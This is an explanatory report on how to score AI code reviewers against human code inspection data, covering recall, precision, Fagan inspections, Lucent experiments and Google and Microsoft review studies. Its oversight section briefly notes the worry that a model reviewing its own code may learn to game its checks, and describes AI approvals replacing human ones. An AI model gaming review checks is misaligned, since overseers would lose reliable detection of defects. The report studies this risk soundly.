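# Measuring AI code review against the record of human code inspection

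## Code review, AI reviewers and how a reviewer is scored

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a computer program, usually before it joins the main copy of the code. A change can be one line or several thousand. Programmers view it as a diff, which shows the removed lines against the added ones. The reviewer has to work out from the diff and the surrounding code it affects whether the program will still do what it should. The main reason for having a second reader is that an author who has misunderstood the task will tend to misread the finished code in the same way.

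Language models now do much of this reading. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company in the summer of 2026. Of these, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a change they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. From here on, "AI reviewer" means a language model that reads a change and reports problems, usually with tools and access to the whole repository (the project's stored code and its history).

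Review also spreads knowledge through a team and gives colleagues a shared sense of owning the code, but these benefits are hard to score. The comparison between AI reviewers and people is based on defects, which are faults that make the program behave wrongly or insecurely. Comments on style and readability are counted separately.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Before the 1970s, programmers mostly reviewed code as a favour to colleagues. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes programmers who, when stuck, asked whoever was available and got their answer aloud or as notes in the margin of a printout. The first formal method came from IBM. Michael Fagan described it in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). Now called formal inspection, it is a scheduled reading of code by a trained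 team, with fixed roles, preparation, a meeting and recorded results.

Fagan's team had four members: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. Each studied the material alone, along with a ranking of the error types found in recent inspections. At the meeting, one member talked the others through the logic, covering every branch at least once. When someone spotted an error, the moderator wrote down its type and severity, and the team moved on without looking for a fix. The moderator issued a written report within a day and later checked that the author had resolved every item. If the repairs touched more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again. Fagan defined an error as anything that causes a malfunction or keeps the program from its specified results, which is close to the meaning of "defect" in this report. His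 sample error list is looser, though, and includes a descriptive comment that needed expanding.

Fagan's planning rates for systems software were 125 lines an hour for each person's preparation and 150 lines an hour in the meeting, so a team of four would spend about 59 person-hours on 1,000 lines before anyone started on the repairs. By the 1990s researchers were asking whether the meeting was worth the time, and Kamalı and colleagues cite a study by Votta in which reviewers found most defects while preparing alone. Open-source projects such as the Linux kernel could not have held meetings because their contributors lived all over the world, so contributors posted changes to mailing lists and debated them by email. Google built a web tool for review in 2006, and GitHub, the code-hosting platform that launched in 2008, made the pull request the usual form of code review.

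A pull request is a set of changes that an author submits for review before merging them into the main code. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists the stages. The author works on a branch, which keeps the changes apart from the main code, then opens the request, discusses it with reviewers, revises, and merges. One or a few colleagues comment on particular lines and then approve the change, reject it or ask for another round, while automated tests run. Researchers call this everyday practice modern code review. A review usually takes between a few hours and a day.

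The lighter process also leaves a poorer record of defects. Fagan's moderator filed a count of errors by type and severity, but anyone measuring reviewers from a pull request has to read through the conversation and decide which comments pointed at real defects.

### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer starts work at the same point as a human colleague, when someone opens a pull request or adds commits to one. The model receives the diff and can then search the rest of the repository, for example to find code that depends on the functions the author changed. Most early systems supplied only the diff. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had the whole repository and could execute code. Commercial products now work in a similar way. Copilot,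 GitHub's AI assistant, runs command-line tools to validate the code under review, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026). Anthropic's *Code Review*, the manual for a service built on its Claude models, describes several agents that read the change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks each candidate against the code's behaviour and discards the false ones. The service removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines, or posts a notice if it finds nothing. A run takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25, whereas GitHub estimates that a Copilot review costs between five cents and five dollars, depending on the effort level. Copilot's new top tier assigns eight agents to the same change and merges their findings, according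 to Pogorelec's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026).

### Advice and oversight

An organisation may want an AI reviewer's comments simply as help for the author. A colleague still reads the change, and if the AI reviewer overlooks a bug, the author is no worse off than without the tool. Oversight is a more demanding use, because it means checking work well enough to catch serious faults, accidental or intended, before they do harm. People rely on that check, so a serious defect that gets through is a failure of the safeguard, and possibly nobody will look for it later.

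Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall, meaning that their reviewer would miss more defects, in exchange for fewer bad comments, because they reasoned that developers bypass a noisy tool. They considered a comment worth posting only if the expected saving from a correct finding outweighed the effort of checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm. That seems right for advice, and partly right for oversight, since a safeguard catches nothing once developers switch it off. But the same rule justifies flagging a possible security hole at a much lower probability than a possible typo, so a single threshold tuned for developers' patience may be wrong for the rare defect that matters most. The same post warns against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

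Vendors have begun to move from the first use to the second. When Anthropic launched its code review service, it said approval was "still a human call" (*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*). It now documents a policy file that sets how many people must approve a change to a given part of the repository and where Claude may approve (*Claude Approvals*). On 1 September 2026 GitHub introduced Copilot approvals that count toward the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators choose which files it covers (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). GitHub's general documentation still advises customers to supplement Copilot's review with a human one.

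Opinion is sharply divided on how far AI should replace human code review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. Newman and colleagues contrast an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents, "Code must not be reviewed by humans", with guidelines from the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP that require human review of every pull request.

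The argument has become pressing because AI writes so much of the code, though estimates of the share vary. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and put the share at 42% of committed code. In a 2026 survey of about 400 engineers by the trade publisher LeadDev, most teams put it at a quarter or less.

A second LeadDev survey, from November 2026, asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe about code review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. That figure is a rough indication at best, because the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and stands to gain if review looks like a problem that needs a product. 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code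 before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

In the survey, 74% of respondents always or usually have a person verify what the AI tool flags. This check removes false alarms but doesn't catch defects the tool missed. Only 22% said their organisations track escaped defects, those that pass review and are found later. Without that count, an organisation has little idea how often its reviews miss defects.

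Another worry is that when the same model writes and reviews code, as in OpenAI's coding product, it may learn to game its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues look for signs of this but admit that they have no clean direct measure of it.

### Scoring a reviewer on 100 changes

Suppose a human or AI reviewer reads 100 code changes. A tester has planted one serious defect in each of ten changes and knows the other 90 are clean. The reviewer flags six of the ten defective changes, identifying the actual defect each time, and wrongly flags nine of the clean ones.

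| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with a defect | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Clean changes | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of changes that contain the kind of defect being looked for, in this example 10 of 100 (10%). Recall is the share of the defects present that the reviewer reports, 6 of 10 (60%). Precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that are correct, 6 of 15 (40%). The false alarm rate is the share of clean changes that the reviewer flags, 9 of 90 (10%).

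People often confuse the false alarm rate with the share of reports that are wrong, which is one minus precision. In this example, the reviewer's nine mistaken reports are 60% of its 15 reports and 10% of the 90 clean changes. The 60% is relevant to a developer working through the comments, and the 10% to someone who wants to know how often sound code gets held up. Precision also falls as defects become rarer, even if the reviewer has not changed.

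For oversight, the second column of the table matters as much as the first. Before review, each change had a 10% chance of containing a defect. Of the 85 changes that passed, four still contain one, a little under 5%. A clean result therefore roughly halves the risk, which is useful but far from a guarantee.

The obvious score, the share of correct verdicts, is a poor one because a reviewer that never flagged anything would get 90 of the 100 right, while this reviewer gets 87.

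A real change, unlike one in the table, may contain several defects and receive several comments. Recall therefore has to be calculated over defects and precision over comments, while the false alarm rate is still calculated over changes. If a reviewer comments on something harmless in a defective change, the comment is a false alarm and the defect still counts as missed.

Published figures need sorting into these categories before anyone compares them. Fagan's "error detection efficiency" is recall, the number of errors an inspection found divided by the number present beforehand. He put it at 82% for one business program, though he could learn of the errors that inspection had missed only through later testing and use. Anthropic has reported that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. That is a share of findings, not a false alarm rate, and it depends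 on engineers noticing and marking the incorrect ones. The company also says that 54% of its pull requests now get substantive comments, up from 16% before. OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and authors change the code after 46% of those comments. These numbers measure how much the reviewers comment and how often people act on the comments. Recall cannot be calculated from them because nobody had a full list of the defects in those pull requests.

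### The steps of the job

Judging an AI reviewer against the human record comes down to the following work, in this order:

1. Set the human baseline, meaning the recall and false alarms of human reviewers under stated conditions, first for formal inspection and then for everyday code review.
2. Build the test: decide which defects count, and who draws up the reference labels, the list of defects that the scoring treats as the truth.
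3. Score the AI reviewer and compare it with people.
4. Set a limit on false alarms.
5. Find out how the reviewer's warnings and clean results change what human reviewers do.
6. Check whether the measured detection rate carries over to other code.
7. Estimate what every reviewer misses, above all where AI checks AI.
8. Decide what the reviewer may approve, and keep checking it in use.

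## What formal inspections caught and missed

Fagan's finding that inspection caught 82% of errors comes from a single program, and from a procedure quite unlike one reading of a code change. Both facts limit its use as a human baseline for AI reviewers.

### Fagan's 82%

Fagan's four-member teams went through the whole procedure, from preparation to follow-up, once on the design before anyone wrote code and again on the code after it compiled cleanly. Team members prepared mainly to understand the material, and Fagan expected them to find most errors in the meeting. He gave teams checklists of things to look for, such as whether a test used the right variable or a branch led to the right place. He also limited sessions to two hours, because teams found fewer errors after that until they had spent some time on other work. At his planning rate of 150 lines an hour for systems software, one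 session covered about 300 lines.

The 82% comes from the insurer Aetna, where two programmers wrote a COBOL program of 4,439 statements (not counting comments) in 1975. Three to five people took part in the inspections. Fagan reports that the design and code inspections together found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing and preparation for the acceptance test found another 8, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none. The inspections therefore found 38 of the 46 errors detected per thousand statements, or roughly 169 of 204 in the whole program.

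Fagan doesn't divide the 38 between design and code, so we can't tell how well the code inspection did by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that every error was present for both inspections unless the first caught it, and that each inspection independently caught 58% of the errors present. Together they would catch 1 − 0.42², or 82%. The Aetna result is therefore compatible with a code inspection that missed about four errors in ten.

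The 46 also includes only known errors. If another 10 per thousand statements lay undiscovered after six months, the true recall was 38 out of 56, or 68%. Six months without an error may mean that the program was nearly clean, or that its users never ran the faulty parts.

The 82% is also not evidence for slow, careful reading, because the Aetna teams covered 539 statements an hour in their code meetings, about three and a half times Fagan's planning rate for systems software. He thought inspections of business applications could go faster. He gives a lower figure for one systems project, where reading was presumably slower. The two inspections there found about two thirds of all errors reported during development, and he adds that either one alone must have found less.

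### What other companies reported

Twenty years later there were enough published figures to compare. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects*, collected them so that a company could tell whether its own inspections were any good. Hewlett-Packard reported that inspections in one division typically found 60 to 70% of defects. The British computer maker ICL reported 57.7%. On a real-time system of about 700,000 lines, code inspections found 64% of defects, design inspections 54% and testing 38%. An IBM project in Britain reached 93%, but again that was the share found by all inspections over the product's life. (Briand and colleagues also restate Fagan's 38 and 46 as plain counts of defects, which makes the Aetna evidence look about a quarter of its real size.)

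The estimates of recall for code inspection alone were a minimum of 19%, a most likely value of 57% and a maximum of 70%. The minimum and maximum have different denominators. The 19% comes from a Hewlett-Packard sales and inventory system and is a share of only the defects that testing could also have found. The 70% comes from Bull, another computer maker, and is a share of the defects known when system testing ended, before customers could find more.

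What Briand and colleagues wanted to benchmark was the money saved, and their formula for code inspection followed by testing is simple:

saving = recall × (1 − cost per defect in inspection ÷ cost per defect in testing)

The most likely values were 1.46 hours per defect in inspection and 6 hours in testing, so the formula gives a saving of 0.57 × (1 − 1.46/6), or 0.43. A simulation then drew 2,000 combinations of values from the collected ranges and gave an average saving of 39% of the effort spent detecting defects. The formula is also useful for AI reviewers because it shows that the saving cannot exceed the recall, however little effort a review takes.

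Briand and colleagues knew that companies with disappointing inspections had little reason to publish, so they shifted the recall values downwards and checked how often simulated projects kept the same grade on their five-level scale. At least three quarters did so until the shift exceeded 15% of the range. They thought the literature would have to be quite biased to have a larger effect, but they left the question open. The check supports the grading scale more than the 57% figure, which could still be too high by an amount nobody has measured.

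### Why the average in the literature is 34%

Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Software Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, found much lower recall, with a mean of 34%, a median of 30% and a range of 8.5% to 92.7%. The survey gathered results from experiments and company reports, covering inspections of design and other documents as well as code. The individual entries don't support using the 34% as a modest human baseline.

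The 8.5% comes from an experiment by Biffl and Halling that compared four ways of reading. Wagner lists its results by two-hour intervals of reading time, up to eight hours. Readers with a checklist found 8.5%, 17.7%, 20.9% and 19.5% of the defects in the four intervals. If the intervals are successive parts of the same readings, the shares should be added, giving about 67% for the full eight hours. Wagner does not say whether the same readers appear in every interval. Either way, this one experiment supplies 16 entries, none above 21%, that pull the average down. Without them, the mean is about 45% and the median about 40%, depending slightly on how one enters results published as ranges.

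The highest figure in Wagner's survey, 92.7% for NASA's space shuttle software, is the combined yield of a whole programme of inspections. It adds the 85.4% of defects that inspections found before a build to the 7.3% that other inspections found. The lowest figure, by contrast, may cover only part of one reading.

Even the corrected average mixes students with professionals, single readers with teams, and design documents with code, so it is more a summary of the literature than a measure of any one reviewer's performance.

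### Programs with a list of faults

An experimenter can avoid much of the trouble with denominators by giving everyone the same programs and keeping a list of the faults in them. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, did this with 74 people in three rounds. The first two rounds used 29 and 13 advanced students at the University of Maryland. The last, in 1984, used 32 professionals with an average of ten years' experience, from NASA and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation.

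The experiment used four small programs with 34 known faults in total: a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list-processing functions and a program that maintained a database of references. Programmers had made all the faults in the last two programs during development. The first two had a mixture of such faults and seeded ones. Basili and Selby supplied the code without comments, which they considered the worst case for a reader.

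Each participant worked on three of the programs, using a different technique on each. In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification, all without running the program. In functional testing, they chose test inputs from the specification without seeing the code. In structural testing, they read the code and wrote tests to execute every statement, and only afterwards compared the output with the specification. Basili and Selby varied which person used which technique on which program, so that a strong reader or an easy program would not favour one technique. Everyone in a round worked on the same program on the same day, so nobody could pass on hints.

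Among the professionals, code reading found 16 percentage points more of a program's faults than the two testing techniques did on average (95% confidence interval, 10 to 22 points). This is a strong result for reading, particularly since they mostly used functional testing in their jobs. The students' results supported reading less. In the first round, reading and functional testing did about equally well, and in the second, no technique did better than the others.

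Wagner gives average overall recall for code reading as 59% and 38% in the two student rounds and 57% for the professionals. The professionals' standard deviation was 21 points. If their scores were roughly normally distributed, about two thirds fell between 36% and 78%, so recall varied widely across people and programs.

Wagner also labels a second set of results from the same experiment (47%, 39% and 36%) as code reading, but these look like the figures for structural testing. Basili and Selby report that professionals scored 11.2 percentage points higher with functional than with structural testing. Given that gap, the 16-point lead for reading and a reading score of 57%, structural testing comes out at about 35%, close to the 36% in Wagner's list. The figure to use for code reading is therefore 57%.

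The code readers also gave the most accurate estimates of how much they had found. This is useful in a safeguard because someone who knows that a reading was poor can ask for another.

Whether reading beats testing in general is less clear. Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006), in *What do we know about defect detection methods*, compared 12 studies and found the results somewhat inconclusive. They recommended inspection for requirements and design but testing for code. This question matters less for a human baseline than the conditions of the experiment. The participants had small, complete programs with written specifications, whereas a reviewer of an ordinary code change often has neither a full specification nor a program small enough to understand in one sitting.

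### The Lucent experiment

Basili and Selby's participants worked alone, on code that was not going into a product. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) studied how much the organisation of an inspection matters in real development. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* reports their randomised experiment on a live project at Lucent Technologies. Over 18 months, developers wrote more than 55,000 new lines of C++ for a compiler that supported the company's telephone switches. The researchers controlled how the developers carried out 88 inspections.

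When an author had a piece of code ready, on average about 300 lines, a researcher working with the team picked the type of inspection and the reviewers at random. An inspection had one, two or four reviewers and either one session or two, with a different team in each. In some of the two-session inspections, the author had to repair what the first team found before the second team began. Lucent's normal practice was one session with four reviewers.

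The reviewers came from a pool of 11 experienced developers with inspection training, although few of them knew C++ well. They looked for defects during preparation instead of just studying the code, and had no checklists. Porter and colleagues set no time limit, but the developers generally kept to Lucent's limit of 300 lines in at most two hours of preparation. The researcher attended 125 of the 130 meetings to make sure the records were accurate.

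Porter and colleagues found that four reviewers did not detect significantly more defects than two. Splitting a group into two separate teams had no significant effect on detection either, nor did making repairs between sessions. A single reviewer in a single session did worse than a team of two or four, and the researchers dropped that arrangement after seven inspections. They also dropped repairs between sessions, which had doubled the typical wait for the final meeting in two-person teams from 10 working days to 20.

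The result for larger teams is puzzling because they should have found more defects in total. In the typical inspection, no two reviewers reported the same defect during preparation, and members of four-person teams individually found as many defects as members of two-person teams. Porter and colleagues noticed that larger teams discarded more of the issues that individuals brought to meetings, and suspected that some of those issues were real defects.

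The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from adding two reviewers. Only 13 inspections used the four-person arrangement, and 26 used two people in one session. A simulation run beforehand had suggested that five inspections of each kind would be enough to reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in recall. But that estimate depended on how much the number of defects varied from one piece of code to the next, and the experiment's results varied widely.

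More importantly for a baseline, Porter and colleagues could not calculate recall, the share of defects found, because nobody knew how many the code contained. They instead measured defects found per thousand lines, with a median of 12. They tried to estimate how many defects the reviewers missed from the overlap in what they found, but there was too little overlap for the method to work.

### How often human reviewers were wrong

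The Lucent records are valuable because they include reported issues that turned out not to be defects, which most inspection studies leave out. After repairing the code, authors recorded how they had handled every issue, and the researcher interviewed them. Porter and colleagues counted an issue as false if the author changed nothing, and as maintenance if the author changed the code only to make it more readable or bring it into line with coding standards. They counted it as a true defect if the code had to change to meet the requirements or the design, or to make the system more efficient.

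Of the issues that teams recorded at meetings, 18% were true defects, 60% were maintenance issues and 22% were false. Individual reviewers did worse during preparation, when only 13% of the issues they wrote down were true defects, about half were false, and the rest concerned style and maintenance.

At 12 defects per thousand lines, the author of a 300-line piece of code would receive about 20 issues, of which three or four were true defects. Experienced developers tolerated this in their normal work. But it would be unfair to compare the meetings' 18% precision directly with an AI reviewer's, because the same meetings had a precision of 78% if useful maintenance comments count as correct. A fair comparison requires sorting the AI reviewer's comments into the same categories first.

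These figures rely on the code authors' judgement, which is a weakness. When an author wrongly dismissed a report, a true defect was counted as a false alarm. But the authors judged the reports after trying to repair the code, so they knew more about each issue than they had at the meeting.

Meetings filtered out about 26% of the issues that individual reviewers brought, which helps explain why the recorded issues included fewer false ones. About 30% of the defects were found only at the meeting. That is less than Fagan expected, since he thought teams would find most errors there, but more than the roughly 5% Votta found in design inspections. A baseline that counts only what people find alone would therefore understate what these teams caught.

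None of this amounts to a false alarm rate, because nobody knew which pieces of code were free of defects.

### Who reads, and how fast

In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) fitted a statistical model to the same 88 inspections to explain why some found 20 defects and others none. Three things predicted the number of defects found: the size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and whether either of two particular reviewers was on the team. Together these explained about half the variation. Adding team size, number of sessions or repairs to the model made no significant difference.

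The reviewers differed in both the kind and number of issues they reported. Two raised few issues of any kind. Another two raised many, but most were rejected in the meetings. One of the two reviewers who stood out in the model found almost as many true defects as maintenance issues, which was unusual for someone on the development team.

The model should be treated with some caution because Porter and colleagues chose its factors by trying combinations on the same data they were explaining. Particular authors also wrote particular parts of the compiler, so the effects of author and subject matter are hard to separate. Still, the importance of individual reviewers in the model is consistent with the wide spread among Basili and Selby's professionals. A human baseline from two or three reviewers could easily reflect those individuals more than reviewers in general, so it should be drawn from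 a larger group and include their spread along with their average.

The same records also show that precision, the share of reported issues that were true defects, fell over time. Inspections found significantly more true defects in the first three months than later, but the number of issues reviewers raised did not fall correspondingly. The reviewers may have got worse, or the code authors may have learned to avoid real defects but not complaints about style.

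The best-documented data on reading speed come from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs uncrewed planetary missions for NASA. In *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, Kelly, Sherif and Hops (1990) analysed 203 inspections from 1987 to 1990. Only 34 were of source code; the others covered requirements, designs and test documents. The average inspection involved 5.2 people, took 27.7 hours of staff time, covered 35 pages, and found 4.2 major and 13 minor defects. That is between six and seven hours of staff time per major defect, if all the time is attributed to finding major defects.

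Teams that covered more pages in an inspection found fewer defects per page. Since meetings had a two-hour limit, more pages generally meant faster reading. Slower reading might well have raised recall. But documents with more defects also take longer to discuss, which may partly explain why some teams covered fewer pages.

Kelly and colleagues also compared code inspections with audits by a single reviewer, and the inspections found about three times as many defects per page. The audited code was entirely new, while much of the inspected code was reused. New code might be expected to contain more defects, so the comparison may, if anything, understate the inspections' advantage. But the code was not assigned at random, and the analysis favored inspections by excluding 11 inspection reports from teams that had broken basic rules, so the results only show how inspections performed when people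 followed the procedure.

Larger collections also lack a figure for recall, which can't be calculated from recorded catches alone. Shull, Feldman and colleagues (2007), in *Full Life-Cycle Defect Management Assessment*, assembled data on 1,334 inspections and 6,110 defects from three sources within NASA, and planned to extend their model later to the defects that inspections missed.

### Baselines that can be used

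The literature contains fewer usable figures than it appears to. An AI reviewer that reads a program once is most like a professional code reader working alone. A service that runs several agents and then checks their findings is more like a team inspection. Fagan's combined figures suit either kind of AI reviewer only if it also inspected the design. The table omits Wagner's overall average because it doesn't come from a single set of conditions, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's defects per page because they can't be converted to recall.

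| Human baseline | Result | Who read | Defects | Reading speed | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional code reading (Basili and Selby, recall from Wagner) | Recall 57%, standard deviation 21 points | One person | Natural and seeded | Reader's choice | 28 listed faults in three small programs |
| Student code reading (same sources) | Recall 59% and 38% in two rounds | One person | Natural and seeded | Reader's choice | 22 and 27 listed faults, three programs per round |
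| Code inspection in companies (Briand and colleagues) | Recall 19% to 70%, most likely 57% | Mostly teams | Mostly natural | Varied | Varied; the 19% counts only defects that testing could find, the 70% those known after system testing |
| Design and code inspection combined (Fagan) | Recall about 67% for a systems project, 82% at Aetna | Teams, three to five people at Aetna | Natural | 539 statements an hour in Aetna's code meetings | Errors reported during development for the 67%; errors known after six months' use for the 82% |
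| Issues from individual preparation (Porter and colleagues) | Precision 13%, true defects only | One person | Natural | Usually up to 300 lines in two hours | All issues the reviewers wrote down |
| Issues recorded at meetings (Porter and colleagues) | Precision 18%, or 78% with maintenance included | One, two or four reviewers plus the author | Natural | Same preparation, then a meeting | All issues the teams recorded |

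## What everyday code review catches

A pull request with an AI reviewer usually also has one human reviewer, who reads a small change between other tasks. This person works under harder conditions than the code readers in Basili and Selby's experiment and may not be looking mainly for bugs.

### One reader and no meeting

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the process at Google using logs of about nine million changes made between January 2014 and July 2016. The median change altered 24 lines. Fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer, and the median review took less than four hours. Median approval times were about 15 to 20 hours at AMD and in three Microsoft projects, though much of that time was presumably spent waiting.

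In the Google data, developers reviewed a median of four changes a week and spent a median of 2.6 hours a week reviewing them, or about 40 minutes a change. At Fagan's planning rates, a team of four would spend about 85 minutes of staff time on 24 lines. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that a typical change at Google gets at most half the staff time of a formal inspection. The real share is probably lower, because some of those reviews covered much larger changes.

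Everyday review also lacks the meeting, where reviewers at Lucent found about 30% of the defects. Comment threads may make up for some of that loss, but nobody has measured how much.

Finding bugs is not always the main purpose of code review either. One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review chiefly to make developers write code that others could understand. Developers at Microsoft expected review to focus more on bugs. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), surveyed 873 programmers and testers and 165 managers at the company. In each group, 44% ranked finding defects as their top reason for reviewing. Another 39% of the programmers put improving the code first, meaning its readability and consistency rather than its correctness.

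### What reviewers write about

Most of what reviewers report would never make a program fail. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, recorded nine review sessions at a company that makes engineering design software and collected the defect logs from 23 reviews by students. They separated functional defects, which may cause a failure when the code runs, from defects that only make the code harder to understand or change. After they removed false positives, the second kind made up 77% of the company's defects and 85% of the students'. The share in the earlier Lucent meetings was also 77%, again excluding false issues.

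These reviews were still meetings, so they were closer to a relaxed inspection than to a pull request. The code's authors had also tried out the main functions before the review, which would have removed some functional defects. However, Mäntylä and Lassenius counted doubtful cases as functional, which would have raised the functional count.

To study everyday review, Bacchelli and Bird took 200 random discussion threads from Microsoft's review tool and sorted their 570 comments by subject. The largest group, 29%, concerned code improvements. Another 14% concerned defects, mostly simple logic errors such as a forgotten corner case. Five comments were about security.

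Their sample included only threads with at least two comments, which may have left out many plain bug reports, because a code author who agrees with a comment often just fixes the code without replying. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), Bosu, Greiler and Bird found that 88% of threads with a single comment were useful to the code's author, compared with 51% of longer threads.

The most quoted figure comes from a short talk paper by another Microsoft group, *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) report that about 15% of reviewers' comments indicate a possible defect and at least half concern maintainability. They don't say how many comments they counted or how they chose them.

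Review comments are an imperfect record of what a review achieves, since authors ignore some of them and fix things that nobody mentioned. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) therefore classified the changes that authors made to their code during review. They looked at more than 30 open-source projects that said they reviewed their code, and found that only ConQAT, a tool for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules, did so for every change. Authors and reviewers discarded between 7% and 35% of review suggestions, depending on the sample, and 10% to 22% of the changes were not prompted by a comment.

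| Study | Sample | Unit counted | Share that was functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, company | 9 reviews, 388 defects | Defects, false positives removed | 23% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, students | 23 reviews, 371 defects | Defects, false positives removed | 15% |
| Bacchelli and Bird | 200 threads, 570 comments | All comments, including replies | 14% |
| Czerwonka and colleagues | Not stated | Reviewers' comments | About 15% |
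| Beller and colleagues | 249 tasks, 1,469 changes | Changes to the code during review | 19% to 31% |

The agreement is impressive given how different the projects were. But Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blog post replying to Czerwonka and colleagues, points out that this agreement does not show that reviewers miss bugs. Suppose a change contains three defects, and a reviewer reports all three along with 17 remarks about style. Defects make up 15% of the comments, but recall is 100%. If the change had contained 30 defects, the same 20 comments would mean a recall of 10%.

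The 15% figure is compatible with reviewers finding a possible defect in most reviews. The five Microsoft projects that Bosu and colleagues studied averaged nearly eight comments per review. If 15% of those indicated a possible defect, there would be an average of slightly more than one such comment per review. But several comments may concern the same defect, and a possible defect may turn out not to be one.

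Sadowski and colleagues come closest to counting how often a review finds a bug. They asked developers about one change each had recently submitted, and 2 of the 44 who answered (5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 15%) said the reviewers' comments had identified a bug. To calculate recall, we would need to know how many of the 44 changes had a bug. Reviewers caught a little under half of the buggy changes if one in ten had a bug, and less than a quarter if one in five did. Google's automated checks had also examined the code and may already have caught the easiest bugs.

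### Useful comments and familiar code

Precision is nearly as hard to measure from everyday review as recall. Bosu and colleagues estimated that 65.5% of 1.5 million review comments were useful, with a range of 63% to 69% across the five projects. They asked seven developers to rate comments on their own changes, labelled another 844 comments themselves, and trained a classifier on the combined set. The classifier relied most on whether the author later changed the code within a line of the comment. In cross-validation, 89% of the comments it marked as useful were useful, and it identified 85% of the useful ones.

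"Useful" included corrections to spelling and indentation, so Microsoft's 65.5% is comparable to the 78% of Lucent's recorded issues that were either defects or worthwhile maintenance, but not to the share of an AI reviewer's bug reports that are correct. Turzo and Bosu report that code authors in earlier studies marked 20% to 44% of reviews as not useful, so the Microsoft figure is not unusual.

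Reviewers wrote more useful comments when they knew the code. Among reviewers who had never reviewed a file before, 32% to 37% of comments were useful, compared with 65% to 71% among those who had. The figure levelled off between 70% and 80% after about five reviews. A likely reason is that finding defects requires more understanding of the change than any other aim of review, as developers told Bacchelli and Bird.

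Beller and colleagues, by contrast, found that the reviewer's identity had no significant effect on how many changes authors made in 973 ConQAT tasks. But some of ConQAT's developers had worked together for more than eight years, and the number of changes is a poor measure of how many defects remained. The Microsoft result matters more for a human baseline. An AI reviewer will probably look better when compared with hired strangers who don't know the code than with the project's own staff.

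### Size and speed

The best-known advice on how much code to review at once comes from SmartBear, a company that sells review software. In 2006 it completed a study of its own product at Cisco, where 50 developers working on a teleconferencing system had reviewed every change for ten months. CM Crossroads published SmartBear's account, which covers 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code. In it, SmartBear advises reviewers to read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at less than 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

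SmartBear had an interest in showing that light, tool-based review works, and it analysed the data itself. The sample is also odd, because the average review covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum. Either a few very large reviews make up most of the total, or the count includes a lot of unchanged code.

Sources may also differ in what they count as a "defect". SmartBear tells readers to expect at least 50 defects per thousand lines of new code. Inspections at Lucent found a median of 12 true defects per thousand lines, or about 52 when maintenance issues are added in the proportion found there. SmartBear's figure therefore probably includes many maintenance issues, which this report counts separately.

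SmartBear measured effectiveness by defects found per thousand lines, which fell sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines. SmartBear took this to mean that reviewers were missing more. Conley, discussing the full study on a blog, was troubled by another result, that reviewers found defects at a steady rate whatever the circumstances. A steady rate is enough to produce the fall. A reviewer who spends an hour on every change and logs 15 defects, SmartBear's typical rate, finds 75 per thousand lines in a 200-line change and 15 in a 1,000-line one. If the code is equally buggy throughout, recall has dropped. But large changes often contain moved or generated code with few defects, in which case the reviewer may have missed very little.

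The advice on speed has the same problem. Conley quotes the study's finding that defect density was below average in 87% of the reviews that went faster than 450 lines an hour. Hurried reviewers may miss defects, but reviewers also get through clean code quickly because they have nothing to write down.

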